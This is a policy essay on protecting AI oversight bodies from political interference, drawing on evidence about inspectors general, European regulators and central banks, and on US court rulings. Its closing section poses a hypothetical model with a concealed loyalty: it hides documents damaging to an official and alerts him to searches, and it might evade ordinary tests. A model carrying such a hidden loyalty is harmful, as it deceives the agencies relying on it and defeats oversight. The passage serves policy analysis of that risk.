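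A government can also weaken watchdogs without dismissing anyone. In September 2025 the inspectors general's joint council told Congress that the White House budget office would not release the council's funding for the coming year, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. The council runs Oversight.gov, where the public can find inspectors general's reports.

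Older research is more reassuring about officials without a secure post. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, asked permanent inspectors general about acting ones, who hold the job temporarily. Most who answered did not think acting inspectors general were inherently less independent, though most thought they looked less independent, especially when applying for the permanent job. Acting inspectors general and their employees generally reported that temporary leadership had no effect on their offices' work, according to Government Executive's *Acting Inspectors General Can Get More Done Than You Might Think* (2018). These are officials' opinions of themselves and their colleagues, and only nine acting inspectors general took part.

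The case of Charles Edwards, an acting inspector general at Homeland Security, is a reason not to rely on such opinions. Whistleblowers alleged that he ordered them to remove damaging information about the Secret Service and evidence that implicated White House staff. He was seeking the permanent job at the time (Hudak 2016). If they were right, the hope of being appointed led him to suppress damaging information, as people usually expect the threat of dismissal to do.

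### Regulators in western Europe

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) tested whether legal protection makes regulators more independent in practice. The study covered 87 agencies in 17 western European countries, working in fields such as competition, energy and food safety, and collected the dates of service of 321 chief executives.

Their measure of formal independence combines 22 features of each agency's legal rules, including whether the head has a fixed term, on what grounds the government can dismiss her and who controls the budget. For actual independence they used two measures that researchers had developed for central banks:

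- **Turnover** is one divided by the average number of years that chief executives stay. An agency whose heads stay for five years on average scores 0.2.
- **Political vulnerability** is the percentage of changes of government that a change of chief executive follows within six months.

They put both on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the result from one, so that a higher score means more independence.

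Agencies with more formal independence also had more actual independence by this measure. So did agencies in countries with a stronger rule of law, and in countries where more parties or institutions must agree before the government can act.

The study is careful, but it supports legal protection as a whole more than protection from dismissal in particular. Only four of the 22 features concern dismissal. In the statistical model, whether an agency's head had a fixed term also distinguished strongly protected agencies from weakly protected ones better than whether she could be dismissed.

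Long service is also hard to interpret, since a head may stay for 15 years either because governments leave her alone or because she always does what they want. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 chief executives who had served for at least 12 years and found little sign of subservience, but their data don't cover the agencies' findings.

Governments rarely dismissed chief executives outright. More often, they declined to reappoint one whose term had ended. Portugal's competition chief, Abel Mateus, lost his post this way after quarrelling with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities. A rule against dismissal doesn't protect an official who needs the government's approval for a second term, as members of the EU's scientific panel on AI do.

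Researchers could easily calculate these scores for AI bodies. CAISI, which lost three directors between February 2025 and July 2026, would get a poor score. But the score would not measure whether its tests were accurate.

### Central banks

Researchers have studied central banks for longer than any other protected body. Central banks seldom expose wrongdoing, but they make decisions that governments dislike, and the resulting interest rates and inflation are public.

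*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. It scored each central bank's legal charter and calculated how often the bank's governor changed. In industrial countries, inflation was lower where the bank had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear link to inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. One likely explanation is that the law mattered where governments usually obeyed it. High inflation could also cause turnover, because a government may respond to it by firing the governor.

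Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, measured pressure directly. She used regular country reports from two business information firms to record when a government was pressing its central bank, and whether the bank was resisting or giving in. Of the 118 central banks she covered from 2010 to 2018, about 10% faced pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Banks with strong legal independence often faced it too. Pressure was associated with higher inflation and was more likely from governments with few checks and balances.

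Her method can find only pressure that somebody noticed. Econbrowser's *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, in which she explains the research, cites an earlier scholar's point that a bank may be independent by statute while everyone accepts that the government will get its way. Such a bank might appear in her data as facing no pressure.

A later study, *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used some of the same country reports. Many kinds of government try to influence their central bank, but public pressure is far more common under populist ones. When populist governments publicly pressed legally independent banks, interest rates tended to fall and inflation to rise, which wasn't the case when other governments did so. The researchers argue that a leader who doesn't mind a public fight can win concessions without changing the law.

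This finding matters for AI because legal protection seems to work partly by making interference embarrassing. It restrains a leader who would suffer politically for attacking a regulator much more than one who would gain from it. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) note that central banks' legal autonomy has increased markedly over recent decades, but that prominent cases of political pressure have renewed concern that governments can get around it.

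### Why the effect of protection is hard to isolate

A government that respects independent officials is more likely both to pass a law protecting them and to leave them alone, so legal protection and freedom from interference will tend to occur together even if the law has no effect. Hanretty and Koop partly dealt with this problem by taking account of each country's rule of law. But a country-wide score doesn't measure its current ministers' attitude to one regulator.

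A comparison of agencies within one country has similar problems. Brookings' *Political appointees harm the integrity and efficiency of government* compares how much money US inspectors general recover for each dollar of their budgets. They recover less in agencies with more political influence, such as those with more political appointees. The Education Department's office recovered $6 for every dollar, against an average of $13. Political interference may explain the differences, but so may the amount of money each agency pays out. The Social Security Administration is one of the least politicised agencies and has one of the two highest returns, but it also pays out enormous sums, which gives its inspector general much more to recover.

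A more basic difficulty is that nobody can count the reports that officials suppress. Suppose two watchdogs each publish ten critical reports in a year. One found ten problems and published them all, while the other found twenty and buried half. An outsider sees the same record for both. If misconduct rises enough, the second watchdog may publish more reports than before while hiding most of what it finds, making its government look better supervised.

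Officials can also avoid writing the report at all. An analyst who expects trouble may choose a safer subject, leaving no draft for a journalist to obtain. This makes the measured effect of weak protection smaller than the true effect. The measured effect can also be too large, because after a well-known dismissal people may see political motives in every delay.

*Trump v. Slaughter* may eventually allow a better test. The ruling threatened protection from dismissal at many commissions at once, for reasons unrelated to any commission's findings. Researchers could compare changes in the commissions' work after the ruling with changes at the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*. The comparison would be imperfect because Trump had been dismissing commissioners for more than a year before the ruling.

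### Officials who spoke and officials who gave way

Some officials publish critical reports even without protection from dismissal. On 10 February 2025, just over two weeks after the mass dismissals, Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, published a critical report on the administration's dismantling of the agency, according to Public Citizen. The report, as quoted in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, warned that oversight of humanitarian aid had become "largely non-operational". Martin lost his job the day after the report was published.

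Martin's report was already public, so dismissing him couldn't undo its publication. In his case, the power to publish did what protection from dismissal is meant to do, but only once, because an official in his position may not be in office to follow up an alarming finding.

Other watchdogs have also continued to publish reports. NOTUS reports that Homeland Security's inspector general disclosed that the department had delayed or denied more than 20 requests for information in six months. The Education Department's inspector general's office devoted a section of one report to the limits the department had placed on its work. Britain's AI Security Institute continues to publish even though its head has no legal protection from dismissal.

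Other protected officials have given way to political pressure. Before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the Federal Reserve, for low interest rates. The law did not let Nixon remove a governor over a policy disagreement, yet the Federal Reserve kept rates low. Economists still disagree about how far Burns was yielding and how far he agreed with the policy.

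A more recent example is the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. But one employee told NOTUS that the office had not started "a couple jobs" in 2025 because they were not going to go anywhere, and that staff now spend extra time on a report's tone because they are nervous about the administration's reaction. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that job security isn't enough, because an auditor who depends on a department for documents still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

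Together with the cross-country studies, these cases suggest that protection from dismissal influences what officials do but does not determine it. It probably matters most for officials who are willing to speak but have a career to lose, and for problems that take several reports over several years to establish.

### Who could expose a false AI report?

Cavallo could show that Argentina's figures were false because anyone can look up the price of milk. Critics of central banks can look up inflation. Who could make a similar check on a frontier AI report depends on the kind of report.

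| Frontier AI report | Who else has the facts | Could outsiders detect a false account by the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone, where the developer must publish it | Yes, by reading the original |
| Incident notice | The developer, the victims and sometimes outside researchers | Often, if the incident affected somebody outside the company |
| Test results for an unreleased model | The developer, and any partner in a joint test | Rarely before release, and only partly afterwards |
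| Summary of risks from internal use | The developer | Hardly ever |

Incident notices are closest to the Argentine case. Outside researchers traced thousands of edits on DseWiki to OpenAI's agents without government help, so an official who denied the incident would have been easy to contradict. Test results are much harder to check. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but usually with its safeguards on, and they can't repeat a classified benchmark. If their results were more alarming than the government's, officials could reply that the two tests measured different things.

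The developer nearly always knows the truth, but it may not want to contradict the government. Most of the Argentine economists who received threats stopped publishing, and seven provinces, which depended on federal money, said they would no longer publish their own inflation estimates. An AI company that sells to the government or fears its regulators is in a similar position. It may also prefer the false result if the real one would hurt sales.

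Disclosure then depends on the officials who did the work. NOTUS could compare the Veterans Affairs report with earlier versions because somebody gave it the drafts. Someone who gave reporters results from the classified AI benchmark could go to prison.

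## What kind of body could still hold a US government to account with these reports?

The most promising design is an office that collects, analyses and publishes frontier AI reports for Congress and leaves fines and lawsuits to others. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss commissioners who use executive power, but the Supreme Court left some room for bodies that only gather and share information. It is unclear how much room, because no court seems to have ruled on such a body since June 2026. The office could tell legislators, prosecutors and voters what it had found, but it would depend on them to stop an official.

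### What *Buckley* allows

The legal basis for such an office is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about campaign finance. In 1974 Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members. The Supreme Court held that, under the Constitution, only "officers of the United States", whom congressional leaders may not appoint, could make the FEC's rules and take people to court. But the commissioners could keep their "investigative and informative" powers, because Congress could have given the same work to one of its own committees.

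That work was much like the work of a body that receives frontier AI reports. The law required candidates and political committees to report their donations and spending, and the FEC received, published and investigated the reports. *Buckley* therefore supports an office outside the president's control that receives compulsory reports from private parties, as long as somebody else punishes those who don't file.

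*Buckley* was about appointments rather than dismissals, but the Supreme Court cited it in *Slaughter* when it accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, as long as it doesn't "foist those agencies upon the President". All six justices in the majority joined this passage. Roberts mentioned the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University as examples of organisations that Congress chartered without necessarily giving them executive power, but these are poor guides to a public office that reads confidential safety reports.

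Lawyers disagree about how much the Court will tolerate. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) considers the related case of advisers who recommend decisions in disputes before an agency. It concludes that protecting them from dismissal "should not be problematic" if the agency doesn't in practice treat their advice as final. It also warns that it would be hard to attract very good people to such posts.

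Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, is more doubtful. In Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter*, he points out that ordinary executive agencies also send Congress thousands of reports, so reporting doesn't set independent commissions apart. He thinks the Court may always treat every commission's power as executive. His objection is strong against commissions that both regulate an industry and write reports, but weaker against an office that only informs Congress.

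### When reporting becomes enforcement

Parts of *Slaughter* support the opposite conclusion. Roberts described both investigative and prosecutorial powers as "quintessentially executive", and wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A law that makes OpenAI file a report is such a mandate. If the body receiving the report demands missing documents or fines the company for filing late, a court could easily find that the body is executing the law.

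Congress has long compelled private people to give it information. In the 1920s a Senate committee was investigating why the Justice Department had failed to prosecute corruption under Attorney General Harry Daugherty. His brother, an Ohio banker, refused to testify. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court held that a committee may compel testimony it needs to legislate. So the executive isn't the only branch that can demand information, even when the information concerns the executive's own misconduct.

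The two lines of cases are consistent if the outcome depends on the purpose of the demand. The FTC investigates companies to enforce the law against them, whereas a congressional committee investigates to decide what the law should be. A reporting office would be safest if it investigated only to inform legislation, as a committee does, and passed suspected violations to a prosecutor. But federal prosecutors answer to the president. Congress can partly work around this because a federal statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against private companies without going through the Justice Department.

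*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits what Congress can ask its own officers to do. A 1985 deficit-reduction law required the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. Congress could remove the comptroller general for faults such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ruled that deciding which cuts the law required counted as executing it, and that Congress may not keep the power to remove an official who executes the law. An AI office that answers to Congress could therefore call a model dangerous, but the law couldn't require an agency to withdraw the model just because the office called it dangerous.

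If the office had to judge case by case which incidents were serious enough to report, a developer could cite *Bowsher* to argue that it was interpreting the law and therefore executing it. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the thresholds, deadlines and types of reportable incident into the statute.

The 1985 law contained a backup procedure in case a court struck down the comptroller general's role. The Court used it, so the comptroller general lost the new power and kept the existing terms of office. In *Slaughter*, the FTC lost its protection from removal and kept its powers. Before the ruling, Point of Order's *An Outline of Congress's Interest in the Slaughter Case* (2025) argued for the opposite remedy because Congress gave the FTC those powers believing that the commissioners would use them without political interference. Roberts left that argument for a case that raises it.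 An AI reporting law could instruct courts to strike down the power first if they find one of the office's powers incompatible with its protection from removal.

### The privacy board's case

The closest current test case involves the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how federal counterterrorism work affects privacy and civil liberties. In 2014 it reported that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records lacked an adequate legal basis. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, and two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

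According to Bloomberg Law, the appeals judges reasoned that a law must expressly restrict the president's power to dismiss officials like the members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and that the board's law doesn't. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reports that the members' lawyer answered in November 2026 that Congress had shown its intention in other ways, by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting an important clause from its statute. There is no sign of a decision yet. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, thinks the case could affect how other agencies operate.

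The judges could decide the case on the statute's wording without ruling on the constitutional question. Congress would then know that it has to state any protection explicitly, but it still wouldn't know whether the Constitution allows it to protect a body that only reports.

The US Commission on Civil Rights studies discrimination and reports to the president and Congress. Since a 1983 fight with President Ronald Reagan over dismissals, it has had eight members, four chosen by the president and four by congressional leaders. No more than four may belong to one party, and the law explicitly allows the president to dismiss them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Before *Slaughter*, some appeals judges suggested that protection from dismissal might survive only for purely advisory bodies like this one. An AI commission could copy this design, but its votes could end in a tie, and it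 would need the attorney general to enforce its subpoenas.

### An office that works for Congress

GAO is the established model for a watchdog outside the executive. It has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. An AI office on the same model would pass four of the five tests, because the president couldn't dismiss its head, instruct its staff, stop it from publishing or close it. *Bowsher* would prevent it from passing the fifth test, on enforcement.

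This legal position proved useful to GAO in 2025, when Trump's cost-cutting team, DOGE, tried to place people inside the agency. GAO replied that, as a legislative branch agency, it was not subject to DOGE or executive orders, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025). CAISI could not have made that argument because it is part of the executive branch.

The weak point in GAO's independence is appointment, because the president nominates its head, the comptroller general. A commission of ten members of Congress is supposed to recommend at least three candidates first. In late 2026 the White House nominated Eric Ueland without that process, after Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, asked it to send nominees to him. Ueland is a deputy director of the White House budget office, whose spending freezes GAO had repeatedly found unlawful.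 The committee approved him in December by eight votes to seven, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. The full Senate had not yet voted, and Republicans hoped to confirm him before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general, told senators that he would not be anyone's "lackey", and he may prove more independent than his critics expect. But if the Senate confirms him, he will have a 15-year term, which Congress can shorten only by impeaching him or by passing a joint resolution. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The protection that kept Trump from dismissing the last comptroller general would also make it hard for the next Congress to remove Ueland.

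Congress could avoid this by choosing the head itself. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate already appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation. *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (Lawrence, 2026) suggests bringing the comptroller general's nomination fully inside the legislative branch too. But either chamber can remove the budget office's director by a simple resolution, so an AI office would need stronger protection from a majority that wanted to help its own president.

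An administration can also refuse to cooperate. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Ueland's office of refusing to help with GAO audits. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* calls such refusals a common tactic across the administration. Russell Vought, who runs the budget office, told agency heads to regard GAO's reports and legal opinions as non-binding. GAO can sue for some records, but not for those about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence. An administration might try to apply that label to the NSA's tests of AI models.

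GAO mostly needs documents that agencies hold, but an AI office would have an advantage because frontier AI reports come from developers. If the law required developers to file directly with the office, an agency's refusal to share documents would matter much less, except for results that only the government has.

A third line of attack is to deny that the office belongs to Congress. Lawrence reports that America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, was suing GAO in January 2026, arguing that it is an executive agency. If a court agreed, the reasoning in *Slaughter* would probably let the president dismiss GAO's head. GAO is more open to this argument than an office that only reports would be, because it can also rule on how agencies spend money.

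Finally, Congress can close its own office. It stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, in 1995.

### Copies for both parties

Developers could also send their reports directly to congressional committees, with copies for the senior members of both parties. New York will do something similar with its yearly summary. Nobody in the executive can dismiss or instruct these members, and they can speak without a superior's permission. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee, and the Supreme Court later held that the government could not prosecute him for it.

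Giving the minority its own copy matters most when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, because a committee chair may then choose not to read a report. A 1928 law lets seven members of the House oversight committee demand information from an executive agency, which in principle helps the minority. But when Democrats used it to ask about the lease of Trump's Washington hotel, they spent years in court and dropped the case in 2023 without a final ruling on whether members can enforce the law. If reports were filed directly with the minority, it wouldn't have to request them from an agency.

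Incumbents could respond by classifying the material, which would limit who could read it and make members reluctant to discuss it. The majority could also change the rule on minority copies. Developers could fairly object that every extra copy makes a leak of trade secrets or dangerous technical details more likely, and they might write blander reports as a result. Most members lack staff who could tell an alarming test result from a routine one, so this design works much better with a technical office that explains the reports.

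From January 2027, the new majorities' committees can subpoena developers' reports without a new law or the president's signature, though a future majority could stop asking for them.

### Publication by a fixed date

The FEC must publish campaign filings within 48 hours, which leaves officials little discretion to protect an incumbent. This deadline helps even when the commission is weakened. The FEC lost its quorum in 2025, after Trump dismissed one commissioner and others left. It could no longer vote on enforcement cases, but campaign reports continued to appear on its website.

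A government can still break a duty to publish, so someone outside it must be able to sue. The law requires the White House budget office to post its instructions on how agencies may spend their money. The office took the website down in March 2025 and restored it in August, after two watchdog groups won in court. Five months is a long delay for a warning about a dangerous model, but it is better than the open-ended silence at CAISI, which has no deadline anyone can enforce.

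AI reports are harder to publish than campaign accounts because some of their contents would help attackers. A workable law would need to allow redactions, and officials could then redact whatever embarrassed them. Congress could limit this abuse by requiring the developer to publish its own redacted version, as Illinois does with audits. It could also give the full text to members of both parties, who could object if the redactions went too far.

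### A commission that the president can dismiss

If Congress wants one body to both receive reports and enforce the law, it probably has to accept that the president can dismiss the members. It can still make dismissal less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, so that a commission with too few members cannot act, or requiring more than a simple majority for decisions. On a commission with three members from one party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one member of the minority party to agree.

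Kelliher explains how a president could defeat these rules. Party balance doesn't require the president to appoint anyone from the opposition. He could leave those seats empty, or fill them with supporters who left his party just before their nomination. Where a quorum is a majority of the members in office, a single loyal member can run the commission if the other seats are empty, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has operated with a single commissioner for more than a year. A fixed quorum prevents this, but a hostile president can then dismiss enough members to stop the commission from working at all.

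Rules requiring party balance and fixed quorums may not survive either. Kelliher expects lawsuits claiming that they unduly restrict the president. Notice & Comment's *Slaughter Marked the End of Administrative Agencies' Independence* also warns that the ruling's logic threatens the agencies' bipartisan structure and perhaps their ability to operate. Congress could at least order an AI commission's staff to keep publishing developers' filings when there is no quorum.

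A duty to give reasons for a dismissal adds little. Trump ignored a similar duty when he dismissed the inspectors general, and the judge who found this unlawful did not reinstate them. A written reason might embarrass a president who cares about seeming fair, but the commission would still fail the tests on dismissal and instructions.

This design works best under divided government. Kelliher notes that a Senate controlled by the other party can refuse to confirm the president's candidates unless he also nominates some of that party's choices. The other party will control the Senate from January 2027, but the protection would last only as long as its majority.

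### Protection for the people who run the tests

Civil service protection could help an engineer who refuses to change a test result, but it doesn't give the engineer a right to publish the result. It helps with only the first two of the five tests, and only for people below the head.

The protection has also become less reliable. The administration has moved tens of thousands of posts into a less protected category and changed who runs the bodies that enforce the rules. Trump removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. He also dismissed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which normally hears appeals from employees who lose their jobs, and an appeals court upheld that dismissal in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* may also affect civil service protection itself, which rests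 largely on 19th-century Supreme Court opinions. No court appears to have extended the ruling to that protection.

Congress could avoid some of this by employing the testers itself. GAO staff, for example, bring their complaints to GAO's own appeals board instead of to one whose members the president can dismiss.

### Outside auditors and employees

Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the ruling makes private auditors more attractive. A president can't fire the head of an auditing firm, and politicians would deal with the firm only occasionally, for example when its licence came up for renewal. Auditors could also check the government's claims. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, it didn't explain the security concern, according to Anthropic. The public had to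 trust either evidence it couldn't see or a company defending its own product.

Wilf-Townsend describes the best evidence on auditors' weaknesses, a study of factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and her colleagues. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common fund and checked their work, reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Illinois's audit law requires auditors to be independent of the developer, but the developer still hires them. A federal law could copy the Gujarat reforms.

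Random assignment would protect auditors from developers, but auditors would still depend on whoever grants their licences. Under the draft Great American AI Act, that would be CAISI, which is inside the Commerce Department. An administration could refuse to license a troublesome auditing firm without interfering with any report. Wilf-Townsend accepts that auditors can't and shouldn't be completely independent, since a public body has to supervise them. He also notes that courts may limit how much public power Congress can give private firms.

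Employees are the last resort when a company and an official both want to keep something quiet. They don't need a superior's permission to speak up, but they risk their careers, and prison if they disclose classified results. A protected right to take classified concerns to members of both parties would help them more than a general promise against retaliation, particularly if the agency that investigates retaliation answers to the president.

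### Where the federal bills would send reports

Most federal proposals would send the reports to the executive branch. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license AI developers, but *Slaughter* has since ruled out a body in that form. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme in the Department of Energy, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. That programme would have far more power than CAISI but no more independence, because the president can dismiss the secretary of energy.

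The two proposals to write CAISI into law, the AI Security and Innovation Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would also leave it in the executive branch. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would instead protect employees of AI companies who take concerns to members of Congress as well as to federal agencies, but it wouldn't require the companies to report anything.

None of these proposals creates an office in the legislative branch to receive frontier AI reports or requires developers to send copies to both parties. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, so supporters will have to reintroduce them and could then change who receives the reports.

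### A model with a concealed loyalty

Suppose a senior White House official asks a developer for a version of its model that quietly leaves out documents that could harm him and alerts him when anyone searches for them. The model would otherwise work normally for the agencies that use it. The developer refuses and describes the request in a report.

No current law clearly requires the developer to write that report. The official's request hasn't injured anyone, so it is unlikely to count as an incident under California or EU law. It isn't a control incident under the federal practices either, because the model would be doing what an official wanted. The developer would also have reasons to say nothing. In early 2026 Anthropic refused some of the Defense Department's contract terms, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. Wilf-Townsend notes that a federal court blocked the measures,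 but a smaller company might not survive long enough to win.

The table assumes that the developer reports the request anyway. Its last row describes an office that doesn't exist. Congress would choose its head, reports would have to be published by a deadline, and both parties would receive copies.

| Recipient | Duty to report the request | Who could bury the report | What the recipient could do |
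|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None | The NIST director, the Commerce Secretary or the White House | Test the model for hidden behaviour, if the developer agrees |
| Classified process | None; it covers cyber abilities | The NSA director or the president | Pass the matter to superiors, perhaps as classified information |
| FTC | None, unless the commission demands relevant documents | The commissioners, whom the president can dismiss | Act against a developer that deceived its customers, but not against the official |
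| EU AI Office | Probably none if the developer refused | The European Commission | Question the developer and restrict the model in the EU |
| California's emergency office | Probably none | The governor's appointee | Pass the report to the legislature or the state attorney general |
| Office in the legislative branch | Only if Congress includes such requests | Its head, but members of both parties have copies | Publish, brief Congress and refer the case to prosecutors |

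The first three recipients fail because the official, or the president he works for, has power over the people who read the report. The official has no such power in Brussels or California, and a governor from the other party might be glad to publicise the case. But neither the EU nor California has authority over a federal official, and the European Commission might not want to accuse a White House adviser during a trade dispute.

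The legislative office does better because suppressing the report would require the cooperation of its head and of legislators from both parties. Even with such an office, publication might be the only certain consequence. The request may not be a crime, and if it is, the federal prosecutors who would bring the case work for the president. Congress could hold hearings, subpoena the developer, refuse to fund the project or impeach the official, but removing him would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

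The case is harder if the developer agrees to build the model, because its executives would leave the request out of every report. A well-hidden loyalty might not show up in ordinary tests, but an auditor with access to the training records might find it, or an engineer might disclose it. The official could also avoid the large developers by asking a contractor to modify an open-weight model. A reporting law that covers only developers of frontier models would not apply to that contractor, so the duty would also have to cover contractors that modify models for the government.
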